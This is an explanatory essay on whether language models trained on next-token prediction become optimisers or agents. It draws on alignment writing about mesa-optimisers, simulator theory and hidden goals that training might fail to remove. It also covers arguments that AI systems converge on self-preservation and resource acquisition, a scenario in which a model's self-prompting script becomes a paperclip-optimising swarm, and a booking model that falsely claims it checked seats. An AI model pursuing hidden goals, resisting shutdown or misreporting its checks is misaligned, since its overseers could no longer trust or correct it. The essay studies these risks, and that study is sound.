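# Do generative models resist agency, and what would turn a large language model into an optimiser?

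## The question, and four things "optimiser" can mean

A generative model is a program that has learned the probability distribution of some body of data and can produce more data of the same kind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin as generative models of text. They learn from a huge number of documents which words tend to follow which. An agent acts as it does because of the effect it expects, and would act differently if the effect were different. Predicting text doesn't obviously require a goal, but a good predictor can write what a person with a goal would write, and developers now train these models further to carry out tasks. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a text predictor stays a non-agent, becomes an agent as it gets larger, or becomes one only if someone turns it into one.

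An exchange of comments from 2022 covers most of that disagreement. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), by Jozdien, proposed using language models for safety research because they don't have preferences in the way an optimiser does. Prompting selects likely outcomes, regardless of which is best. If asked for a great many paperclips, such a model describes somebody buying them at a shop rather than trying to turn the world into paperclips. Under the post, Evan R. Murphy, who had written about detecting optimisers by looking inside networks, asked whether generative models "inherently incentivize non-agency". He saw some hope in language models having grown very large without seeming to produce anything like agency. But they were still far from fully simulating the world, and agency might become natural as they got closer.

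Jozdien replied that the models have a strong bias against agency, "in a very conceptual sense", and named three ways this bias could fail. Past a certain scale, an optimiser might predict better. Training might take a different path and end up at an optimiser. Or pushing a predictor hard enough, with reinforcement learning for instance, might easily turn it into an optimiser.

Jozdien had written that a model trained to do well over the next several tokens, instead of only the next one, would "realistically" end up with an optimiser inside it. Murphy thought this was overconfident because the expectation was still mostly theoretical. Jozdien partly agreed, and was unsure how far apart predictors and optimisers are in the space of possible networks.

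Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. At one point the post uses "agency" to mean "being able to optimize at all", which leaves open what optimising is and which part of a language model is supposed to do it.

### From text to a working system

Training begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a document the network reads the tokens so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. The penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a document of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, with $\theta$ standing for the network's adjustable numbers, the total is

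$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the text reads "The capital of Norway is Oslo". A network that gave "Oslo" a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total loss at that position, and one that gave it 0.01 adds about 4.6. The training algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the total, across trillions of tokens. The result is a base model.

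A base model only turns a stretch of text into a list of probabilities for the next token. An ordinary computer program produces writing by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the network again on the longer text. The user steers by choosing the opening words, called the prompt, which restrict the model to continuations that fit them. A continuation can fit the prompt without being what the user wanted. Given "Please book me a flight to Oslo", a base model may well continue with a second traveller's request, as if the page were a travel forum.

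Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. Developers first train the model to imitate examples of helpful answers, using the same log loss as in next-token training. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This trains the model towards whatever earns reward instead of towards text that an author has already written.

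Last, engineers put the trained model in a loop. A program shows it the situation, it writes a command, the program carries out the command with some tool (a web browser, a payment form), and the result goes into the text for the next round. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automating research in cosmology, writes the choice of each action as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}_{t-1}),$$

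where $\pi$ is the policy, the rule that gives each possible action its probability, $\mathcal{G}$ is the goal, $\mathcal{T}$ the available tools and $\mathcal{C}_{t-1}$ everything in the context so far. The goal appears here as one more input. Somebody types it in, and a different goal could go in the same slot tomorrow. The instructions that do this work can be very plain. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) prints the prompt for a model playing a scientific discovery game. The model receives a description of its surroundings and must return exactly one action per turn, along with a short thought and a prediction of the state that will follow. One line reads: "If the last action failed, change strategy."

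### Booking a flight, four ways

Suppose a user asks a language model for the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on Friday. Calling the model an optimiser could mean at least four different things.

1. The network might run an *internal search*. In the course of computing its next token it would represent several itineraries, or several ways of continuing the text, score them against some measure such as price, and write down the winner. The output alone cannot settle whether this happened. A network that has merely absorbed the habit "sort by price, take the top line" would write the same words.

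2. A *simulated agent* might be the one with the goal. Give a base model the opening of a story about a tireless travel agent called Marta, and Marta will hunt for the fare. The network is then the simulator, the rule that moves the story along, and Marta is a character the rule produces. Their aims can come apart completely, because the same network will just as readily write the airline clerk who turns her away, and when the scene ends so does Marta.

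3. The model might show *steering across contexts*, pushing toward the same outcome whatever anybody asked for. Booking the flight for one user and cancelling it for the next is no sign of this; it is only following instructions. Evidence would look more like a model that nudged its flight searches, essays and medical answers alike toward whatever made users press the approval button.

4. The *whole system*, meaning the model with its loop and tools, might be what steers. The airline's site rejects the card, the error message enters the context, and the model tries another site. The flight sells out, and it finds the next cheapest. Take away the loop and the same network writes one command, then stops.

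These questions are separate, so answering one may not help much with the others. Marta can pursue her fare without any search happening in the network, and a booking system can persistently pursue flights even if the model inside it has no tendency of its own to pursue flights or anything else. Much of the disagreement about whether language models "are agents" comes from people answering different questions on this list.

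### Search on the inside, steering on the outside

Two definitions of optimisation distinguish the items on the list further. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, defined an optimiser by its internal structure. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. The definition does not depend on the system's behaviour. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through settings of a network. If the network it finds also runs a search, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

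Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead defines an optimising system by its behaviour. It is a part of the world that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by taking gradient steps to minimise $(x^2-2)^2$. If something overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the following steps bring it back. This program also passes the structural test of Hubinger and colleagues. A bottle cap fails that test because it runs no search, and it fails Flint's because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

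The definitions disagree about trees. For Flint, a tree is clearly an optimising system because it grows back toward its full size after losing a branch, or even after its trunk is cut at the base. Hubinger and colleagues mention plants as organisms that are not trying to achieve anything and only carry out rules that evolution selected.

The post *malign generalization without internal search* gives an example closer to machine learning. It imagines a lunar lander that learned to land in a simulator where the landing pad was always red. The lander learned a few if-then rules: if red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%; if it is to the right, do the reverse; if it is directly below, run both at 35%. These rules involve no search, but the lander heads back to the red patch if it is pushed sideways on its way down, so the lander and the ground together fit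 Flint's definition. Over a moon with a red crater and a blue landing pad, the lander would steer competently into the crater.

The post also supposes that the same if-then shell could call very powerful subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Hubinger answered in the comments that this is just optimisation with an objective that a switch statement selects. He also thought that a system needs real optimisation for its capabilities to be robust enough to be seriously dangerous, though he was "pretty uncertain" of that. The post's author replied that one can invent an objective for anything, even a calculator, but that this explains nothing about how it works. The author is surely right about the bare lander. The 2019 paper had already left the question open for more capable systems. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that search may be neither necessary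 nor sufficient for what worries them, a steady push toward some coherent but unsafe objective.

Disagreement also runs the other way. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, to predict the next item in synthetic number sequences. They found evidence that the networks were fitting a little model of each sequence as they read it, by gradient steps on the squared error

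$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2,$$

where $s_{t'}$ is an item already seen and $\Phi$ is the rule that the network guesses for getting from one item to the next. The authors borrow the word mesa-optimiser for this, and it is a fair use, since something inside the network is minimising a measure. But the only thing it improves is the next guess. Nothing outside the network moves toward a target. Finding an optimiser inside a language model would therefore not show that the model is trying to bring anything about in the world.

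### Which part is the agent?

Flint's definition fits the flight-booking loop well. The loop recovers from a rejected card, and it is highly retargetable, which is Flint's term for a system that a tiny change can easily send to a different target. Changing "Oslo" to "Rome" is enough to redirect the loop, whereas a ball rolling into a valley has almost no retargetability. The definition doesn't identify either the model or the loop as the optimiser, and Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask which one is, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

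Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test for agency. An agent would choose differently if its actions had different effects and it learned of the change. Their example is a mouse on three squares of slippery ice. It goes where it intends with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese were on the right only 10% of the time and the mouse learned this, an agent would start heading left. A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if the heater were rewired to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say that most policies from reinforcement learning also fail once training has finished, because they can no longer change, and that the agent in that case is the policy together with the process that trained it.

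That verdict is hard to apply to a language model. Its weights are frozen too, but much of what guides it is in the text it reads. If someone tells the booking model that the "confirm" button now cancels the order, a capable model will stop pressing it without any retraining, so it would pass the test for that task. It is much harder to find out whether it would pass for an outcome that nobody had typed into the prompt.

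Some philosophers doubt that such tests measure anything objective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that in a maze with no cheese, a mouse wandering at random looks exactly like a mouse searching for cheese. They also ask how anyone could tell a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. For example, the booking system might be aiming for the cheapest flight, or for the cheapest flight on a site it has used before. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well some formal model fits the system. This is a strong objection to asking whether a language model has goals in general, but a weaker one to narrower questions that an experiment can settle, such as whether the system rebooks when the first flight sells out.

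The answer matters because systems with very different goals may still converge on acquiring resources and preserving themselves, since both help with nearly any goal. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Kenton and colleagues cite it. A system whose only goal is to get someone to Oslo does better with more money to spend, and it fails if somebody switches it off before the payment clears. How worrying this is depends on which of the four meanings of "optimiser" applies. If a model writes a character who schemes to stay switched on, the scheme remains fiction unless somebody connects the model's output to a browser and a bank account. A booking loop with the same reason to keep running could act on it, at least until the task is over. A model that steered toward one outcome in every context would have that reason in every conversation, whatever the user had asked for.

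## What next-token training rewards, and why that may resist agency

The fullest argument that predicting text keeps a model from becoming an agent comes from simulator theory, which a writer known as Janus set out in 2022. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* builds on this theory. Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything that moves, but we attribute hunger to the animal looking for food and failure to the student who fails an exam, not to the laws. In the same way, a network can write the travel agent Marta without sharing her goal.

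The analogy proves little on its own. The argument behind it is about what training rewards, and most of that argument follows from the log-loss formula.

### The text is already written

During next-token training, the model's predictions don't change the text it is trained on. Whatever the model predicts at position 40 of a document, position 41 holds the author's token. In the log-loss formula, every $x$ comes from the finished document and only $p_\theta$ depends on the network, so no setting of $\theta$ can make the rest of the document easier to predict by changing its text.

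A comment under the post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives a toy example in which a model has to predict two items in a row. When the first item is 0, the second is also 0, but when the first is 1, the second follows a complicated pattern. A system that could choose the first item would always choose 0, because the second would then be easy to predict. In next-token training, the data fix the first item, so a model gains nothing by shifting its predictions toward 0. When the first item is 1, the model still has to predict the complicated second item, and it also incurs a higher loss on the first.

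The post calls this kind of training "consequence-blind", meaning that the model has no incentive to pick an output because of what that output will lead to. This is different from being short-sighted, since predicting a chess move well may still require the model to consider how the opponent will reply several moves later. The post limits this claim to text that no model has influenced.

Generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, show what happens without this restriction. One network, the generator, produces pictures, and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The generator learns only from how well its own pictures fool the second network. Janus describes one such generator, trained on anime characters, that always drew them in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator could avoid them because it controlled which of its pictures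 were judged. A next-token predictor can't avoid hands this way, because it has to predict the text of any training document about them.

If a base model were an agent whose goal was to predict accurately, we would expect it to try to make text more predictable, improve itself and avoid being switched off. Janus saw no sign of such behaviour, and training gives no particular reason to expect it.

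### Seventy per cent of the time

The training text records people pursuing goals, but the goals conflict. Both players in a chess game want to win, and an archive of speeches contains both proposals and attacks on them. Much of the text doesn't reflect a goal at all. Predicting the year in a timestamp takes knowledge of the world, but no goal explains why the year is what it is. People also often pursue their goals badly because they are tired, mistaken or following a habit. Janus concluded that a single ranking of outcomes would be a poor summary of this data, so the best predictor of the data would not look much like a system that optimises for one.

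Suppose that in some large collection of game records, players who reach a certain kind of position find the best move 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time they play one particular weaker move. If the model gives the best move a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$\ell(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q).$$

At $q = 0.7$ this comes to 0.611 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. At $q = 0.99$ it comes to 1.389. The confident model does slightly better whenever the player finds the best move, but it loses 4.6 nats each time the player misses it. Setting the derivative to zero,

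$$-\frac{0.7}{q} + \frac{0.3}{1-q} = 0,$$

gives $q = 0.7$ exactly. A model that knows perfectly well which move is best will still lower its loss by keeping 30% for the mistake. Training therefore rewards the model for knowing the best move and penalises it for always playing it.

The best prediction also depends on the players. If the record names two grandmasters who find such moves 95% of the time, the best $q$ is 0.95, and for beginners it might be 0.3. In the original example, a program that samples its moves from the model has a $0.7^{20}$ chance, less than one in a thousand, of playing the best move in twenty such positions in a row. If an operator set the program to always take the most probable move, it would play the best move every time and do better than the people it learned from. But the maximising would come from the operator's rule for choosing moves.

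The pressure to match the players' actual frequencies comes from log loss, and other ways of rewarding correct predictions need not produce it. Suppose the model instead had to name one move and earned a point for matching the player. Its average score would be $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which rises from 0.58 at $q = 0.7$ to 0.70 at $q = 1$, so training on that score would push the model to name the best move every time.

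Janus called the general conclusion the prediction orthogonality thesis. It holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. The name refers to an older orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal. Janus added the assumption that agents are predictable in principle. A model can improve by predicting more accurately how bad players lose, so a lower training loss doesn't necessarily make either the network or the characters it writes better at pursuing a goal.

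The thesis applies only to a network that has learned to predict, not to one that has learned some other aim that happens to produce good predictions. Janus stated this condition, and several of the objections below are about whether it holds.

### Likely outcomes and best outcomes

Jozdien applied the same idea to whole outcomes in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*. For every outcome $y$ that fits the prompt's description $c$, the new probability is

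$$p(y \mid c) = \frac{p(y)}{p(c)},$$

and outcomes that don't fit drop to zero. All the outcomes that remain are divided by the same number, so they keep their old proportions.

This explains the shopping trip in Jozdien's paperclip example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among all passages in which someone obtains many paperclips, 95% involve a shop, 4.9% a factory, and 0.1% a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. A model that conditions on the request will describe the shop 95% of the time, whereas an optimiser that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips will always choose the machine, however unlikely it is.

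The difference between conditioning and optimising shrinks as the request gets more extreme. If the prompt specifies more paperclips than the world's steel could make, the shops no longer fit the description, and most of the text that still fits is stories about the machine. Conditioning on a very demanding result can therefore select some of the same outcomes as optimising for it.

The most likely outcome may also not be what the user wanted. Jozdien illustrates this with a time machine from the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. A person decides that a note from the future must contain the password to some system, which should mean that the only consistent history is one in which the note has the right password. But a note reading "Do not mess with time" can also be consistent, and is simpler.

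Another difficulty, raised by a commenter, is that conditioning on a fact about the world is different from conditioning on words that assert it. A prompt that opens "You are a very smart researcher" restricts the model to text that follows such a sentence, and plenty of that text isn't very smart.

### A target at every token

A writer who posts as porby reached a similar view by comparing prediction with reinforcement learning. In *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, porby asks how many steps a system must take for the sake of a later goal. Porby calls the tendency to take such steps "instrumentality", and thinks it is the main reason that some systems seem like agents and others don't. A program that learns a game from a single reward given after thousands of moves has to learn a policy made almost entirely of intermediate steps, none of which is rewarded by itself. A next-token predictor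 takes no such steps in the outside world, because training grades each output immediately.

*Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* compares next-token training with a game that rewards only the final win. If gathering gold always helps to win, a player that cares about gold may earn the same reward as one that cares about winning, so training doesn't favour either. Next-token training sets a target for every output, trillions in all, and an unintended goal has to be consistent with each one. Porby expects this to leave a far narrower range of results, though with no guarantee that all of them are good.

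One commenter objected that rewards in reinforcement learning apply to states of the world, and that calling a prediction loss a "reward" confuses two different things. Porby replied that developers already move between the two. If a simulated robot earns reward only for reaching a distant line, it may never learn to walk, so its designers also reward forward speed. They could keep adding rewards for how the robot moves until the reward fully specified a particular gait, at which point they would be training the robot to imitate that gait.

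The mathematics supports this reply. Let a model with distribution $p_\theta$ sample a guess $y$ for the true token $x$, and pay it $1/p_\theta(x)$ if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. If the trainer treats that payment as a fixed number, the standard reinforcement learning update is, on average,

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla \log p_\theta(x),$$

which is exactly the direction that lowers log loss. The label "reinforcement learning" therefore doesn't settle whether training encourages agency. What matters is how much room the scoring leaves for steps that pay off later.

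Porby gives two cases with more of that room. In one, a model writes a long passage, a critic scores the whole, and the score counts toward the early words too. Training then rewards early words that help the finished passage score well. In the other, a model must explore a building, collect clues, trick gatekeepers and fight monsters before it may submit a single prediction. Although its final task is still prediction, that model would act much more like something that valued its predictions.

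### No reward for agency, but no penalty either

Next-token training doesn't reward steering toward outcomes. Training that penalised such steering would be a much better safeguard, but log loss only partly penalises it.

Suppose a network contains a learned optimiser with some goal in the outside world. If the goal changes a prediction on the training text, the loss rises. For example, raising a probability from 0.7 to 0.99 to serve the goal adds 0.78 nats to the average loss each time such a position comes up, and gradient descent will work against it. But if the goal leaves every prediction on the training text unchanged, the loss is the same as an ordinary predictor's, and nothing in the training signal removes the goal. It could then affect outputs in situations unlike any in training. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a training objective that ignores consequences doesn't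 guarantee a model that ignores them.

Porby considers how such an optimiser could arise. Some process inside the network would have to learn under local conditions that resembled a distant reward more than a target at every token. It would pick up the wrong goal, survive because it was useful for certain predictions, and gradually take over others. Porby calls this path "hard and unnatural", though perhaps not impossible. The process would have to outperform every simpler way of making the same predictions. It would also have to keep the wrong goal from early on, while already being capable enough to hide it. Where training no longer constrains the model, porby mostly expects nonsense rather than competent pursuit of a hidden goal, but says the idea needs testing.

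The reply to the objection is that a goal which doesn't improve predictions wastes part of the network. That is reasonable, but it depends on what gradient descent tends to find, which log loss alone can't establish. Jozdien conceded much the same, writing that the reasons to expect a wide gap between predictors and optimisers "aren't strong arguments".

Porby also reports knowing of no pure predictor that had behaved as if it valued correct predictions. This is decent evidence against an open and general drive to predict, but much weaker evidence against a goal assumed to stay hidden on ordinary text.

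Cohen and Hutter are more confident. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that even advanced systems trained to imitate would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. They note that most of the six involve a story about a subroutine inside the imitator, so the dispute is about much the same possibility that porby tries to trace.

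The brain is a possible counterexample to this argument. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensations and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If the theory is right, a system that learns by prediction can pursue goals. But a brain may have other sources of goals. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), argues that competent behaviour comes entirely from reinforcement learning in brains, but largely from imitation in language models. If Byrnes is right, the comparison shows only that prediction and agency can exist in one system, which is consistent with simulator theory.

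### Predicting a person can be harder than being one

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting human text can be harder than writing it, so a model trained to imitate that text won't necessarily end up about as capable as a human or think roughly as humans do, as some people hope. For example, the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting each line from left to right has to factor the product, which for large primes is far beyond anybody.

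The same holds for a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a piece of text but practically impossible to turn back into it. If a page gives a hash and then the original text, the predictor has to break the code to predict the text, which the page's author already had. Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers, where researchers recorded what they observed and the model has to work it out beforehand. People's mistakes are a milder case, because anyone can blunder at chess but predicting which blunder a particular player is about to make takes real understanding.

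Yudkowsky called the training task harder than being a human. One reviewer objected that being a human has no upper limit either, because people can always get better at what they do. A fair comparison would be between ordinary human performance and a stated level of accuracy at predicting text. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky switched in the comments to a narrower claim, that being human isn't enough to solve the prediction task. That claim is correct, and it is enough to show that training still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level.

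None of this gives the model a goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors and perform them on stage. She is more capable than the character, and nothing in the example implies that she wants what the character wants. The prediction orthogonality thesis allows for this, since it limits a character's skill only by the model's own. But the argument does mean that we can't count on the model being no more capable than the people who wrote its training text. A network under pressure to solve very hard problems internally may also find general methods for solving them, and search is an obvious candidate.

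Yudkowsky ends by saying that these models are not simulators either. The hash example refutes one version of simulator theory, in which the network internally re-enacts the process that produced each document. Re-enacting the author wouldn't help the network predict the answer, since the author started with it. Defenders of the theory say this was never the claim. On their reading, the simulation happens when a program samples token after token, the state of the simulated world is the text so far, and the network supplies the rule for moving from one state to the next. This reading implies very little about what happens inside the network, but the argument for non-agency doesn't need it to, because its premises concern the data and the loss.

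### Harm without a goal

A model with no agency at all could still be dangerous. Suppose someone gives a powerful predictor a page that describes a problem in chip manufacturing and its solution, followed by a problem about a much more advanced technology and a blank space. The model fills in the blank. If its instructions work, anyone who follows them gets the result, even though the model wasn't pursuing it. A harmless-looking training task also doesn't show that the computation behind the answer is harmless.

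A commenter under *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* described how a pure imitator could become dangerous in a few steps. If a model can imitate a conversation among people, it may be able to imitate a committee of ten clever people at a thousand times human speed. If the committee can send messages over a network and read the replies, it begins to act on the world. The person who writes the prompt could also tell the committee that it wants to destroy humanity. Porby agreed, and described the absence of instrumentality as necessary but not sufficient for one route to safety.

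A network without goals of its own has no reason to work against the people studying it, because hiding its reasoning would only be useful as a step toward some further goal. If the condition behind the orthogonality thesis holds, this lack of goals could make the network easier to inspect and correct.

### Which optimiser the argument reaches

The argument applies most directly to one of the four senses of "optimiser", steering across contexts. Training on finished human text doesn't reward a base model for pushing the world toward any particular result, and it penalises the model whenever such a push distorts a prediction on that text. This is good reason to doubt that prediction alone would produce a model that nudged flight searches, essays and medical answers toward a single goal. It isn't proof, because training wouldn't penalise a goal that left those predictions unchanged.

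This argument does little to rule out internal search. Finding the best chess move may require search, and a model has to find that move before it can assign it the right probability. Porby thinks some form of learned optimiser is practically necessary in a sufficiently capable predictor, and doubts only that the optimiser would aim at anything other than prediction.

The theory predicts that models will simulate agents, because a model that couldn't portray a determined travel agent would be bad at predicting text about travel agents.

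The argument does not cover the whole system of model, loop and tools. During next-token training, the model's outputs did not affect what it read next. Once an engineer connects those outputs to a browser, they do affect what it reads, and the lack of such effects in training no longer limits what the system can bring about.

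## How predicting agents produces agent-like behaviour, and why it falls short

People write for reasons. A passenger writes to an airline to get a refund, and the airline's clerk writes back to avoid paying one. A model predicts their letters better if it can infer what each of them wants, which also helps it write the next letter in character. But the imitation has faults, two of which would remain even if the model's predictions were perfect.

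### Working out who is writing

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that language models, as they predict the next word, sometimes form partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. It also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's state of mind affects what they say.

Andreas illustrated both with an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe one set of statements, another third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they conflict. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them. From the network's internal state partway through a new article, a simple linear formula could recover the author's type 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network in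 the average state for the first type of author, it wrote that type's statements 89% of the time. The network can keep to one author's views within an article, but it has no consistent opinions as a whole, since one article it writes may contradict the next.

Experiments on real text support the same conclusion, though less cleanly. Andreas recounts one from 2017 in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked, with 92% accuracy, whether a review was favourable, and forcing its value up or down made the network write praise or complaints. In another, Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of a beaker in a laboratory protocol to mark the beaker as empty. The model then never wrote an instruction to pour from it.

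The example that most resembles having a goal comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. The prompts changed only what the imagined speaker seemed to be trying to do, since neither contained any facts about the test questions.

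Still, the professor got 42% of the questions wrong. Andreas also notes that these experiments cover narrow slices of belief and desire, such as one beaker or one attitude to a product. A model that can infer a goal can't necessarily reach it, either. Planning software typically searches through branching possibilities for as long as it needs to, and a network of fixed depth can't generally do that while computing a single token.

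### Twenty questions with no object

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the resulting behaviour as role play. To make a simple chatbot from a base model, a developer puts a hidden script before the conversation. The script describes a helpful assistant and gives a few sample exchanges, and the model continues it. The user's messages also become part of the script, so a user can steer the assistant into a different role from the one the developer wrote.

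Unlike an actor, a base model doesn't know its part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues show the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one and answers questions about it. The model doesn't pick an object. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think of the model's character in the same way, as a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, which narrows with each new line.

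Like Janus, they distinguish the model from its characters and hold that a base model has no agency of its own. They warn that a character with access to email or a bank account can still do real harm. Their argument is about base models, and they say it is unclear how well it holds after reinforcement learning.

### Asking for a result

A prompt usually describes a speaker or a situation. It is also possible to ask a predictor directly for an outcome, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built a system that works this way. They trained a transformer on recordings of earlier play in video games and simulated robot tasks, which they wrote out as sequences:

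$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots), \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{t' = t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the game, $a_t$ is the player's action, and $\hat R_t$ is the "return-to-go", the total reward the player collected from that point on. During training the return-to-go is known, because the recording has finished. During play, the user enters the return they would like. The network predicts the action that would come next in a recording with that return. A program then carries out the action, lowers the target by any reward earned, adds the new state to the sequence and runs the network again to predict the next action.

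In one small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained the system on random walks through a network of points, with a penalty for every step before the goal. The training data included no expert demonstrations, but they still got the shortest routes by asking for the highest possible return at each point. On a standard set of robot-control recordings, the system averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. Plain imitation of the same recordings scored 46.4, and a leading conventional method of reinforcement learning from recordings scored 63.9. The results on four Atari games were more mixed. The system came close to the conventional method or beat it on three, but on the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15.4 against 104.2.

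Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best-scoring recordings. With plenty of data, this often did about as well as requesting a high return, so such requests seem to work largely by picking out the better part of the data. They are less good at combining parts of different recordings. Suppose one player opened well and then blundered, while another opened badly and finished well. The ideal player would combine the first player's opening with the second's ending, but no recording shows such a game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem of "trajectory stitching" the central limitation of the approach.

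### A plan from a model without a goal

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a LessWrong post by Veedrac, argues that we can't count on avoiding all this by never building the loop and using the model only to answer questions. The post imagines a language model that ought to be safe, since it has no wants, keeps no memory between runs, and can't think for longer than one pass through the network allows. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. Like the model in Jozdien's example, it suggests buying them. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and then runs all of the code.

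The model can write this program without a hidden goal, using only the knowledge that language models can write simple programs and that a helpful expert might use that ability to answer the question. In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it, but Veedrac then imagines what would happen if the user did. One run of the model writes code to coordinate the others, later runs improve that code, and soon many programs built around the network are optimising for paperclips, although the network itself is no cleverer than it was at the start. Veedrac thinks the danger comes from selecting for extremely good answers, and that agents appear because an agent is an extremely good answer to many questions.

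A commenter under *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that the post presents an intuition as if it were an argument, and that agency and optimisation power are clearly not independent. The complaint is fair about the second half of the story, because a lot of code would have to work on the first try for a few lines of script to become a self-improving swarm, and Veedrac offers no evidence that it would. But the first half doesn't depend on the second. If somebody runs the original script, the script and the model together pursue paperclips, which makes them an optimiser in the whole-system sense.

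It is less clear how well they would pursue paperclips. Veedrac mentions that the model invents the command for calling itself, because it has no way to know how it is being run. A programmer writing such a script would know the real command, but the model writes a plausible one and continues as if it were correct.

### Acting on something the model never saw

The invented command is an instance of a general problem that *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses. People act on what they can see and remember, and much of that never gets into the text they leave behind. A model trained on the text learns, correctly, to treat their actions as evidence about the missing facts. When a program samples actions from the model, the model still treats them as evidence, even though they were chosen without observing those facts. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting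 errors auto-suggestive delusions.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and always makes a profit. The recordings show the trades and the profits but not what the trader knew. Suppose that rises and falls are equally common. A model of the recordings will give buying and selling a probability of one half each, which is right. It will also have learned that buying leads to profit:

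$$P(\text{profit} \mid \text{buy}) = \sum_{s} P(\text{profit} \mid \text{buy}, s)\, P(s \mid \text{buy}) = 1,$$

where $s$ is the hidden state of the market, rising or falling. This is right too, as long as the expert is the one buying, because then $P(\text{rising} \mid \text{buy}) = 1$. But when the model itself produces "buy", in effect by tossing a coin, the purchase says nothing about the market. The correct calculation uses the plain probability of each state:

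$$P(\text{profit} \mid do(\text{buy})) = \sum_{s} P(\text{profit} \mid \text{buy}, s)\, P(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The notation $do(\text{buy})$, from the theory of causation, marks an action imposed from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. The model predicts a guaranteed profit but makes a profit only half of the time.

Language models can make the same mistake with facts. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author, because people in the training data who named an author usually knew who it was. Similarly, travel agents who typed "I've checked, and there are two seats left" could see the available seats on a screen. A booking model trained on their conversations could write the same sentence without having checked.

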